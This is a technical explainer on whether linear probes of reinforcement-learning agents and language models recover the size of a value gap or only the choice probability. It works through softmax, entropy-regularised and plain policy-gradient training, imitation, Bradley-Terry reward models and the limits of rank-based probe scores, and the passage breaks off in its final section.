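# Do Probes in Trained Decision Models Read the Size of a Value Gap or Only the Probability of a Choice?

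## What is the difference between a value gap and a choice probability?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Neuroscientists use the mathematics of reinforcement learning to describe how an animal comes to prefer one lever to another, and some researchers now apply it to language models that act in several steps. Both groups try to predict quantities related to a choice from activity inside the decision maker, either the firing of neurons or the numbers that pass through an artificial network. One such quantity is the value gap, which is how much better one option is than the other. Another is the choice probability, which is how likely the decision maker is to pick the better option. The two usually rise and fall together, so activity that predicts one tends to predict the other, and a successful prediction may not show which one the system represents.

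### Action values, policies and the softmax rule

An *action value*, usually written Q, is the reward expected from taking a given action in a given situation. If a slot machine pays one unit with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, pulling its lever has an action value of 0.8. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey of the field, defines Q as the expected sum of rewards from taking the action now and following a fixed rule afterwards, with later rewards discounted for each step of delay.

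That discount has a large effect on the values. One of Murphy's examples is a short corridor with a reward of 1 at one end. In the position next to the goal, with no discount, stepping towards the goal and stepping away from it are both worth 1, because the agent can turn round and collect the reward later. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the step towards the goal is worth 1 and the step away is worth 0.81. If only the immediate reward counts, the values are 1 and 0. So the difference between the same two moves is 0, 0.19 or 1, depending on the discount the designer picks.

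The *value gap* is the signed difference Q1 − Q2, in units of reward. Reinforcement-learning papers more often use the term "action gap", which *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) describes as the value difference between the best action and the second best.

A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the *choice probability* of an option is what the policy assigns to it. A very common policy in models of choice is the softmax rule. With two options it reads:

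choice probability of option 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (Q1 − Q2)))

The number b is the *inverse temperature*. Wilson and Collins (2019) explain in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* that choices are completely random when b = 0, and that the option with the higher value is always chosen when b is infinite. The probability of option 1 divided by the probability of option 2 is exp(b × (Q1 − Q2)), so the logarithm of that ratio, the *log-odds*, is b × gap. A neural network with a softmax output produces one score per option, called a *logit*, and the log-odds are the difference between the two logits.

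### Two gaps with the same choice probability

Wilson and Collins use a pair of slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so the gap is 0.6. An agent with b = 5 has log-odds of 5 × 0.6 = 3 and picks the better machine with probability 0.95. Suppose a second agent has b = 30 and chooses between machines that pay out with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The gap is now 0.1, but the log-odds are 30 × 0.1 = 3, and the choice probability is again 0.95. You therefore can't tell from the choices alone which agent has the larger gap.

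A fee would reveal the difference in value gaps. Suppose the better machine in each pair now costs 0.2 per pull, and the fee counts as lost reward and leaves b unchanged. For the machines paying 0.8 and 0.2, the gap shrinks to 0.4, the log-odds to 2 and the choice probability to 0.88. For the machines paying 0.55 and 0.45, the gap becomes −0.1 and the log-odds become −3, so the agent now chooses the other machine 95% of the time. The gap measures how strong the preference is and how large a fee would overturn it, while a choice probability of 0.95 is compatible with almost any value of either.

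Both agents pull the worse lever about once in twenty tries, but the mistake loses an average of 0.6 in reward with one pair of machines and 0.1 with the other. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) states that, in general, a wrong action loses a lot of reward when the action gap is large, but confusing the two actions is also less likely. In this example, the larger gap doesn't make a mistake less likely because the agents have different values of b.

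### What a model might carry

Suppose that both agents have pulled their levers so often that they have the payouts exactly right. The candidates for what they carry then look like this:

| Quantity | Machines paying 0.8 and 0.2, b = 5 | Machines paying 0.55 and 0.45, b = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate action values | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| Value gap | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Log-odds | 3 | 3 |
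| Choice probability | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of being better | 1 | 1 |
| Ordering | option 1 | option 1 |

A model with two separate action values has the most information. Subtracting one from the other loses information about how good the situation is overall. For example, machines paying 0.95 and 0.85 have the same gap as machines paying 0.55 and 0.45. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, report the neuroscience convention of calling a neuron that follows the sum of the action values a "state" neuron, and one that follows their difference a "policy" or "preference" neuron. The second label is unfortunate here because it covers both the value gap and the choice probability.

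The *advantage* is another quantity that is easy to mistake for the gap. Murphy defines it as an option's action value minus the average value of the situation under the current policy. With two options and a probability p of choosing option 1, that average is p × Q1 + (1 − p) × Q2, so the advantage of option 1 is (1 − p) × gap. For the two agents above, it is about 0.028 and 0.005. An advantage therefore depends on both the gap and the choice probability, and subtracting option 2's advantage from option 1's recovers the gap.

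Converting the gap to log-odds removes the unit of reward. If b is constant and nothing else affects the choice, the log-odds are just a rescaled copy of the gap, so any weighted sum of activations that predicts one also predicts the other. But other things often affect the choice. One of Wilson and Collins's models adds a "choice kernel", a running record of how often the agent has recently picked each option, to the softmax rule alongside the values. If the habit is strong enough, such an agent can have log-odds of 3 between two options of equal value.

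Log-odds can even exist where there are no action values at all. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulate a learner with a single variable, W, which is the log-odds of choosing option 1. A rewarded choice moves W towards the chosen option and an unrewarded choice moves it away, in steps that are smaller the more probable the choice was. This learner comes to prefer the better option, and it never computes an expected reward for either. (How training favours one kind of learner or the other is a separate matter.)

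Converting log-odds to choice probability compresses large value gaps into a narrow range near 1, although the formula can in principle be inverted without loss. In Murphy's table for a softmax policy with b = 1, a gap of 2 gives a choice probability of 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.98, and gaps of 6 and 8 both give 1.00 to two decimals. This flattening is called *saturation*. The slope of the curve is b × p × (1 − p), which is 0.25b at p = 0.5 but only 0.0475b at p = 0.95, so a little measurement noise is enough to hide large differences in the gap.

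The *ordering* records only which option has the higher value, and some policies use only that. An ε-greedy agent takes the higher-valued option except on a small fraction ε of trials, when it picks at random. In the same table Murphy sets ε to 0.1, and the probability of choosing the higher-valued option is 0.95 whether the values are 5.05 and 4.95 or 8 and 2. How much of the gap can be recovered from the choice probability therefore depends on the policy, and under this one only its sign can be.

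### Belief and behaviour

The *probability of being better* is the probability, given the evidence so far, that one option's true value exceeds the other's. It does not belong on that ladder because it describes a belief under uncertainty, whereas a choice probability describes behaviour. Both agents in the table are certain which machine is better, but the softmax rule still makes them pick the worse one 5% of the time on average.

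An agent's belief that an option is best also depends on how much evidence it has, even when the value gap stays the same. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with three options. It has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with 2 successes. It expects a success rate of roughly 0.4 from both the second and third options, so both trail the first by about the same gap. Yet the probability of being the best option is practically 0 for the second and 0.18 for the third, because after only five tries the third option's true success rate could still plausibly be higher than the first's.

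An agent that uses *Thompson sampling* chooses each option with the probability that, given its beliefs, the option is the best one. The method was first proposed in 1933 for allocating effort in clinical trials. The agent draws one plausible value for each option from its beliefs, then takes the option with the highest draw. In the example of Russo and colleagues, the three options have probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18 of being the best, and the agent picks them with those same probabilities. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) notes that the method is also called "probability matching" for this reason.

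With two options and bell-shaped beliefs there is a formula, which Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, give in a slightly more general form:

choice probability of option 1 = Φ((Q1 − Q2) / √(σ1² + σ2²))

Here Q1 and Q2 are the agent's best estimates, σ1 and σ2 are the standard deviations of its beliefs about them, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the softmax. A gap of 0.1 gives a choice probability of 0.92 if both standard deviations are 0.05, and 0.64 if both are 0.2. Wang and colleagues add a parameter that scales the uncertainty, and belief and behaviour match only when it equals 1. The agent's choices resemble those of a softmax agent whose b drops whenever it is unsure, and *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* treats Thompson sampling as a softmax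 rule whose inverse temperature depends on total uncertainty.

Other agents favor uncertain options. Under the "upper confidence bound" strategy, which Wang and colleagues also describe, the agent adds a bonus to each option in proportion to its uncertainty. The agent can then be more likely to choose an option with a lower expected reward. When that happens, even the order of the options by choice probability differs from their order by expected reward.

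Calling something a belief also requires stronger evidence. In *How Does the Brain Compute with Probabilities?*, Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024) hold that neural activity represents a probability distribution only if some mapping links the two and later computations use the activity in a way that is consistent with that mapping and the rules of probability. They point out that one could in principle calculate probabilities from activity in the retina, but that alone does not mean the brain represents them there.

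Neuroscientists also use "choice probability" for a different measure. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* computes it for single neurons while monkeys judge an ambiguous texture, as the probability that a neuron fires more before a decision for its preferred stimulus than before the opposite decision. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron's firing does not predict the choice, and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. *Developmental deprivation-induced perceptual and cortical processing deficits in awake-behaving animals* obtains the same kind of number for the auditory cortex from the overlap between firing rates on trials with and without a response. This measure describes a single neuron, whereas the softmax rule's choice probability describes the whole decision maker, so an animal that goes left 95 per cent of the time may well have many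 neurons that score 0.5.

### Activations, linear probes and held-out tests

Each layer of an artificial neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its *activations*, with one number per unit, and passes them on. A language model has such a list, often called a hidden state, at every layer for every piece of text in its input. Any information about values or choices that the model carries at a given layer must be in that layer's lists.

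A *probe* is a small model that researchers fit to a network's activations to predict some property (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea as a way to study what individual layers contribute. Researchers typically fit a separate probe after each layer, according to *LPASS* (2025), which uses probes on language models that read computer code. Researchers keep probes simple because a probe should measure how easy a property is to decode from the activations. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) reports the worry that a larger probe may learn the task by itself, in which case its success reveals little about the network.

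A linear probe can have thousands of weights, enough to fit a set of examples by chance, so researchers score it on *held-out* examples that weren't used to fit it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had language models navigate 1,400 small grid maps. They fitted linear probes on 1,200 of the maps and kept the rest for validation and testing. Each probe had to predict the values of the four possible moves from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The researchers derived these values from the length of the shortest remaining path to the goal.

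Such a probe learns from graded values, but its score in this experiment is the share of positions in which it ranks the best move first. Luo and colleagues test this ranking rather than the absolute values because a language model may measure value differently than they do. This precaution is sensible, but it means that a probe could earn a perfect score from activations that encode only which move is best, not how much better it is.

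## When does training make a model carry the size of the gap?

Training adjusts a network's weights to raise or lower one number, the *objective*. The choice of objective determines what the network's output must contain once training has succeeded. A network trained to predict action values must output the value gap, up to prediction error, but one trained only to pick the better option can do so perfectly without it. For two options, simple algebra shows how much of the gap each common objective leaves in the output.

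### Training on action values

In *Q-learning*, the network outputs a value for each action. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) trains such networks on simulated mazes and mountain hikes. After each action, the algorithm compares the network's output for that action with the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action, then adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. If the outputs are correct, subtracting one action's value from another's gives the gap in units of reward.

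A network's outputs can be nearly correct and still lose the gap, though. Suppose two actions are worth 10.05 and 9.95. A network that outputs 10 for both has a squared error of 0.0025 per action, but its outputs differ by 0 instead of 0.1. If values range from 0 to 20 across situations, training will reduce much larger errors elsewhere before it reduces this one.

### Training a policy with an entropy bonus

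Other algorithms train the policy itself. Many of them add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the policy is, so that the agent keeps trying different actions. With two options and a bonus of weight a, the objective for a one-step task is:

p × Q1 + (1 − p) × Q2 + a × [−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the probability of choosing option 1. Raising p slightly changes this total at the rate Q1 − Q2 − a × log(p / (1 − p)). At the optimum that rate is zero, which gives:

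log-odds = (Q1 − Q2) / a

With more than two options, the optimal policy gives each one a probability proportional to exp(Q/a), as *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (2022) proves. This is the softmax rule with inverse temperature 1/a. If a is 0.2, gaps of 0.6 and 0.1 produce log-odds of 3 and 0.5, so the larger is still six times the smaller.

Adding a constant to every action value does not change the policy, because it multiplies each exp(Q/a) by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. The policy therefore depends on the gap between the two values but not on their level.

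An entropy bonus also makes training values more like training a policy. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) shows that a version of Q-learning with the bonus makes the same weight updates, on average, as a policy-gradient method that also fits a value function.

In tasks with several steps, the Q in the formula includes the entropy bonuses that the agent expects to earn later. Suppose two moves lead to the same total reward, but the first leaves the agent with one available action and the second leaves it with two equally good ones. Without discounting, the entropy bonus makes Q higher for the second move by a × log 2. Dividing by a gives log-odds of about 0.69, so the agent chooses the second move two-thirds of the time, although the gap in reward is zero.

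When developers fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning, they often penalise it for departing from the starting model rather than for having low entropy. With the usual penalty (the Kullback-Leibler divergence, weighted by a), the same steps give fine-tuned log-odds equal to the starting model's log-odds plus gap/a. Calculating the gap therefore requires the log-odds of both models.

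### Plain policy gradient

Without a bonus, the objective is the expected reward, p × Q1 + (1 − p) × Q2, which is highest at p = 1 whenever Q1 exceeds Q2. The optimal policy is therefore the same for a gap of 0.1 as for a gap of 0.6, so any trace of the gap's size has to come from the path training takes toward that policy.

*Policy gradient* methods climb the slope of the expected reward. Let θ be the log-odds, and suppose that training adjusts θ directly, with the exact slope and in steps so small that training time t is continuous. The expected reward rises with p at the rate Q1 − Q2, and p rises with θ at the rate p(1 − p), so:

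dθ/dt = p(1 − p) × gap

*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) uses a policy with a separate score for each option, and training changes both scores. This adds a factor of 2 at this point, which only doubles the speed.

To solve the equation, note that 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 2 + exp(θ) + exp(−θ), which is 2 + 2 cosh(θ). Integrating from θ = 0, where the policy is indifferent, gives:

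2θ + 2 sinh(θ) = gap × t

Early in training, the left side is close to 4θ, so the log-odds are proportional to the gap. At t = 1, gaps of 0.1 and 0.6 give log-odds of 0.025 and 0.15. At t = 1000, they give about 4.5 and 6.4, so the ratio between them falls from 6 to about 1.4. When θ is large, the left side is close to exp(θ), so the log-odds grow roughly as log(gap × t), and making the gap six times as large adds about log 6, or 1.8.

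The compression makes sense because both policies have about the same reward left to gain. At t = 1000, the policy with the gap of 0.1 picks the worse option 1.1% of the time and the policy with the gap of 0.6 picks it 0.17% of the time, so each loses about 0.001 in expected reward per choice. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and no faster.

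The solution depends on the gap and training time only through their product, so a gap of 0.1 trained for t = 6000 leaves the same log-odds as a gap of 0.6 trained for t = 1000. For tasks with many situations, the slope that Mei and colleagues give includes a factor for the fraction of time the agent spends in each one. If that fraction stays constant and the situations share no weights, a small gap in a common situation can leave the same log-odds as a large gap in a rare one, even within a single model.

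The policy's log-odds also depend on where training starts. If the policy begins at θ = −3, favouring the worse option, it reaches indifference at about t = 260 with a gap of 0.1 and at about t = 43 with a gap of 0.6. The starting point can have a much larger effect with three options. Mei and colleagues simulate rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From respective starting probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy comes close to the optimum within 100 updates. With the 5% and 1% swapped, it first moves to the second-best option and needs more than 7000 updates to leave it. For most of that time, its log-odds don't even rank the options correctly.

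These calculations use the exact slope, whereas real training estimates it from sampled rewards. Lattimore analyses a case with two nearly equal options and many much worse ones. Unless the learning rate is tiny compared with the square of the small gap, the noise effectively "picks a winner" between the two good options while the bad ones drop out. The log-odds between two almost equal options are then large, and may have the wrong sign. (His proof is for a continuous-time approximation, which he believes to be accurate but doesn't prove to be.)

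The agent can still learn the best action despite this compression. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) considers policies that compute each option's score as a weighted sum of its features. If some choice of weights puts the scores in the same order as the rewards, and the features meet a further condition on how much they overlap, policy gradient converges to the best option from any starting point. For example, scores of 3, 2 and 1 meet the ordering condition for rewards of 9, 8 and 1. So a policy may succeed even if its features cannot represent the sizes of the gaps, just as the simulated learner of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein succeeds without action values.

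Putting the entropy bonus back changes the equation to:

dθ/dt = p(1 − p) × (gap − a × θ)

With the bonus, θ stops growing when it reaches gap/a. Mei and colleagues prove that θ approaches this limit exponentially fast, but the rate depends on the probability of the least likely option, which may be tiny. With a = 0.01, gaps of 0.1 and 0.6 should end at log-odds of 10 and 60. Solving the equation numerically for t = 1000 gives about 4.1 and 6.3, almost the same as training without the bonus. I therefore expect log-odds of gap/a only in models trained for a long time with a fairly large bonus.

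### Imitation and preference labels

Imitation training raises the probability that a network assigns to a demonstrator's choices. If the demonstrator picks option 1 with probability q and the network assigns it probability p, the average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = q. The network therefore learns the demonstrator's log-odds, and it learns the size of the gap only to the extent that those log-odds depend on it. A softmax demonstrator with inverse temperature b has log-odds of b × gap. If the demonstrator is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, the log-odds are 2.9 in favor of the better option, however large the gap is.

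If the demonstrator always takes the better option, training keeps raising the network's log-odds of choosing it. Under the same idealised training as before, the log-odds θ follow θ + exp(θ) − 1 = t, so they are the same for every gap, about 6.9 at t = 1000.

Training on a mix of demonstrators distorts the gap in another way. Suppose half of them are softmax choosers with b = 5 and half with b = 30, and the network can't tell which kind is choosing. It learns the average of their choice probabilities, which gives log-odds of 1.3 for a gap of 0.1 and 3.7 for a gap of 0.6. The second gap is six times the first, but its log-odds are only about three times as large, even though each demonstrator's own log-odds are proportional to the gap.

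Preference labels lead to similar arithmetic. A labeller sees two items, such as two answers to a question, and marks the better one. A *reward model* gives each item a score R, and developers commonly train it under the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assumes:

probability that the label favours item 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R1 − R2)))

The loss is lowest when R1 − R2 equals the log-odds that the label favours item 1. If 95% of labels favour item 1, the scores should differ by 2.9. Developers call the scores rewards, but their difference is the log-odds that somebody judges item 1 better. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change this difference.

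*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) gives a standard argument for treating such log-odds as a value gap anyway, applied to a language model that answers with a single token. Softmax choice is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each option's utility and choosing the option with the highest total. If the noise has the same spread everywhere, log-odds are proportional to utility gaps. Buchanan and Foster therefore have to assume that the factor converting utility into logits is constant across prompts, an assumption that matters for any utilities fitted to language models' choices. They also note that as the noise approaches zero, only the ranking of the options can be recovered from the choices.

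With preference labels, the weakest assumption is that labellers' errors have the same spread for every comparison. Nearly everyone prefers 101 dollars to 100 dollars, so the labels may never conflict, and training then increases the score difference without limit even though the gap is one dollar. Two job offers may differ in value by thousands of dollars and still divide the labellers, which keeps their score difference small. The scores measure how obvious a difference is, which matches how large it is only if the labellers' error rate depends on size alone. Early stopping or a penalty on large scores keeps the score difference finite, but its size then depends partly on the stopping point or the penalty.

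Overlapping comparisons help a reward model learn the size of a gap when labels are noisy. If 73% of labels favour A over B and 73% favour B over C, the model's scores differ by 1 for each pair, and it predicts that 88% will favour A over C. A model that gets many such predictions right has a consistent scale of differences, though the unit of that scale still depends on how noisy the labellers are.

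### What the shared layers of an actor-critic network need

Many reinforcement-learning agents have two outputs. The *actor* outputs the policy, and the *critic* predicts the state value, which the training algorithm uses to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The two often share most of their layers, so you might expect the critic to bring the gap into them. But the critic's target is the average value under the policy:

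state value = Q2 + p × gap

For machines paying 0.8 and 0.2, with p = 0.95, the state value is 0.77. Two machines that both pay 0.77 have the same state value but no gap. As p approaches 1, the state value approaches Q1 and contains almost no information about the option the agent rejects.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that sharing layers can therefore cause interference. If the critic's loss dominates, the layers may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. If the actor's loss dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and destabilise training. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) relies on the same difference between what the actor and critic need. Its method trains one actor across several environments and gives only the critic a label for the current environment, so that the critic can learn a separate offset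 for each. An offset that applies to all actions changes the state value but not the gap. The method discards the critic at deployment.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared shared and separate layers directly in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They begin with an imagined agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The most compact representation that still allows the best policy has two states, "accept" and "reject", so it carries only the ordering of the two actions. The critic's most compact representation has one state for each possible state value, which depends on how many parts remain, and it doesn't show whether the current part is defective. Accepting a defective part ends the episode, which loses more reward when many parts remain. The gap therefore depends on both the number of parts left and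 whether the current one is defective, and neither representation is enough to work it out.

They then trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, and estimated how much information the layers carried about various quantities. For PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, separating the layers changed the amounts as follows:

| Information about | Actor's layers, compared with shared layers | Critic's layers, compared with shared layers |
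|---|---|---|
| State value | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |

The critic's gain in value information is expected, but the actor's is surprising because its objective doesn't include predicting value once the layers are separate. Garcin and colleagues considered whether the critic's estimates, which are used in the actor's updates, had taught the actor to extract value. The evidence is against this, since the actor's layers captured about 89% of the value information available in the observations when shared and 90% when separate. Instead, the amount available had grown. The critic appears to influence which situations the agent visits, and observations of those situations contain more information about value.

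A probe may therefore read state value easily from an actor that does not need it, because state value is visible on the screen. Some algorithms also deliberately train the actor to carry it. One of those in the study, Phasic Policy Gradient, periodically trains the actor's layers to predict state value, which improved performance when the batches of experience were large and varied. Garcin and colleagues did not measure the gap between action values, so their results support a difference between what actors and critics need but do not show how much of the gap either one carries. They also trained the actor's layers to predict advantages, which are much closer to the gap, and found no noticeable effect on performance.

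### What a probe should find

The last hidden layer is the easiest place to make predictions. In most networks each output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, plus a constant. The difference between two outputs is then a weighted sum as well, and a linear probe can recover it exactly. For the objectives above, that difference would be:

| Training | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
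| Action values, learned accurately | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Policy with entropy bonus, a = 0.2, at the optimum | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Plain policy gradient, t = 1000 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Imitation of an ε-greedy demonstrator, ε = 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Imitation of a demonstrator who is always right, t = 1000 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 1 |

Probes for the gap and for the log-odds should work equally well on a policy trained to the optimum with an entropy bonus. After plain policy-gradient training, a probe that relies on the log-odds should underestimate large gaps relative to small ones, and overestimate gaps in situations the agent met often during training. After imitation learning, how well this probe works should depend on who the demonstrators were.

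These predictions concern the output and the layer that feeds it. Earlier layers may hold information in any format from which later layers can compute the output. For example, a policy network could compute two action values and then discard everything except their order. Lambrechts and colleagues trained networks to output action values. As training went on, the networks' hidden states came to carry more information about the agent's *belief*, meaning the probability of each possible state of the environment given what the agent has seen. They also came to carry less information about parts of the environment that didn't matter for the task. A later computation still has to derive the gap from this belief.

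Hidden layers may also lack a quantity that would, in theory, be sufficient for acting well. In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) studied networks with memory that control continuous movements. The counterpart of the gap here is the value gradient, which is how the value changes with small changes in the state. It helps determine which of two similar movements is better. The researchers used a stabilisation task for which they could compute the correct gradient. After training on reward alone, a linear probe could read the gradient from most hidden states no better than from the state of the environment. When they added a loss that pushed the hidden state towards the critic's gradient, nearly all of the networks exceeded that baseline.

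## Why does an accurate probe not settle the question?

Suppose a policy follows the softmax rule with the same inverse temperature everywhere, say b = 5. A value gap of 0.6 then always corresponds to a choice probability of 0.95, and each number can be computed from the other. Activations that carry either one therefore carry both. This is the main obstacle to finding a value gap with a probe, because the probe's accuracy can't show whether it reads the gap or only the choice probability.

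### The same information in two formats

*Mutual information*, the standard measure of shared information, is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that mutual information stays the same under any transformation that keeps distinct inputs distinct. If you gave every sentence its own integer, those integers would have as much mutual information with any property of the sentences as a language model's activations do. The softmax curve also maps distinct gaps to distinct probabilities, so mutual information can't distinguish a gap from its choice probability.

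(Rounding sets a practical limit. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the largest number below 1 is about 0.996. If b = 10 and a unit held the choice probability itself, every gap above about 0.62 would round to a probability of exactly 1.)

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information as the improvement in prediction that a restricted family of models can get from an input. The paper's example is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. For linear regressions, usable information comes down to *R-squared*, the share of the variation in a target that the predictions account for. A linear probe's R-squared therefore depends on both the activations and the probe. It can rise from one layer to the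 next without any new information, just as decryption makes a message easier to use without adding to it.

With b fixed, the remaining questions are whether the gap or the choice probability is a weighted sum of the activations, and which one later layers rely on. We can't answer either question with a flexible nonlinear probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that a network with a single hidden layer can represent any function over a bounded range if it has enough units. If the activations hold only the choice probability p, such a probe can still learn to compute log(p / (1 − p)) and divide by b, which recovers the gap exactly.

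A linear probe is a better test of format, but *Use and usability* (2026) stresses that whether a format is usable depends on assumptions about the reader. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes that the probe should copy the component of the model that would use the information. Many components begin with a weighted sum, which a linear probe copies well. They then apply a nonlinear step that could turn a gap into something like a probability, so the model may not use the gap itself to choose, even if the gap is linear in the activations.

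### How closely the gap and the probability correlate

The two formats are also hard to tell apart in practice. Take gaps spread evenly from −1 to 1 and convert each one to a choice probability. The correlation and its square, which is the R-squared of the best straight line between them, are:

| Inverse temperature b | Correlation of gap and choice probability | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
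| 5 | 0.974 | 0.948 |
| 10 | 0.936 | 0.877 |
| 30 | 0.893 | 0.798 |
| Infinite (ordering only) | 0.866 | 0.750 |

At b = 10, a gap of 1 gives a choice probability of 0.99995, so the curve is flat over much of its range, yet a straight line still fits it quite well. The fit depends on b multiplied by the range of gaps. If the gaps ran only from −0.2 to 0.2, the correlation at b = 10 would be 0.998 again.

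Suppose a linear probe predicts the gap with an R-squared of 0.85. If b is 10, the activations could hold the gap with some noise, or they could hold only the choice probability, which allows a score of up to 0.877. The same ambiguity arises if the probe predicts the choice probability instead, because the correlation is symmetric. Even activations that hold only the ordering could predict the gap with an R-squared of 0.75.

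The score would be more informative at b = 30, where a probe that reads only the choice probability can score at most 0.80. But that ceiling assumes that the layer encodes the probability in a single format. A layer has many units, and if they saturate at different points, a linear probe can combine them to recover much of the value gap.

Comparing a probe for the value gap with a probe for the choice probability helps somewhat. If the activations hold the gap plus independent noise and the gap probe scores 0.85, the choice-probability probe should score about 0.75 (0.85 × 0.877) at b = 10. At b = 2, it should score 0.846, and detecting that difference of 0.004 would take a very large test set.

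Neuroscientists face the same problem. In *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub*, monkeys could accept or pass over an object, and the object's value correlated so highly with the choice that a regression with both predictors would have given unreliable estimates. The researchers instead fitted a value model and a choice model separately to each neuron's activity and compared their R-squared. However, the choice model could better fit a neuron whose response to value saturates early, even if that neuron plays no part in choosing.

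Hewitt and colleagues offer a more direct comparison, called conditional probing. They fit one probe to a baseline and another to the baseline together with the activations, then subtract the first score from the second. Information about parts of speech had appeared to fade in the later layers of the language model RoBERTa. When they applied conditional probing with word identity as the baseline, they found that only the part already available from word identity had faded.

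The baseline could be the model's own choice probability. At b = 10, a linear probe on this probability explains 0.877 of the variation in the gap, so the activations can add at most 0.123. If the baseline is instead the log-odds, which are b times the gap, a linear probe on it scores 1 and the activations can't add anything. So while b is constant, no probe, linear or otherwise, can distinguish the gap from the log-odds. Researchers need a design in which b varies or something other than value affects the choice.

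### Scores that ignore the size of the gap

R-squared at least depends on the size of the predicted gaps, unlike many scores that researchers report for probes. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of situations in which the best option gets the highest score, and *pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in the right order. Both depend only on the order of the scores. Neither would change if you cubed every option's score, or applied a different increasing function in each situation.

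*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. *proxymate* (2026) proves that a strictly increasing transformation leaves AUC and rank correlations unchanged, because it keeps every pair of scores in the same order and these measures depend only on that order. By contrast, the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, depends on numerical distance, as *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) points out.

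A rank correlation between predicted and true gaps is a stricter test than pairwise accuracy because larger gaps must get larger predictions. But using the choice probability as the prediction still gives a rank correlation of 1, because it keeps the gaps in the same order. At b = 10, for example, gaps of 0.3 and 0.9 become probabilities of 0.953 and 0.9999.

Accuracy can even improve when the sizes of the value gaps are removed from the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) replaced the scores of responses to each prompt with evenly spaced ranks, which keep the order but not the size of the gaps. Models trained on comparisons based on the ranks were substantially more accurate than those trained on comparisons based on the original scores, especially with little data. The ranks spread out responses that were nearly tied, so moderate errors were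 less likely to reverse their order.

Luo and colleagues scored their action-value probes on language-model agents by top-1 accuracy on grid maps and by pairwise accuracy in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Both scores depend only on how the probe ranks the actions. On the maps, a score that also depended on the size of the gaps would hardly have helped. Each legal move takes the agent either one step closer to the goal or one step further away, because the agent can always step back and a path on a square grid alternates between two colours of cell, as on a chessboard. The values of two legal moves therefore differ by either 0 or 2 steps, so knowing which move is better, or that they tie, is enough to determine the gap.

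Luo and colleagues also fitted a probe to the remaining distance from every cell on the map and measured its average error in steps. That score does depend on size, and the probe was much more accurate than a rule that ignores obstacles. This is good evidence that the activations carry graded values of positions, but it doesn't test for graded gaps between the available moves.

### The target sets the units

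A probe's output takes its units from the data used to fit it. A logistic probe computes a weighted sum of activations, converts the sum to a probability with the logistic function, and compares that probability with yes-or-no labels. The fit is best when the sum equals the log-odds of a "yes".

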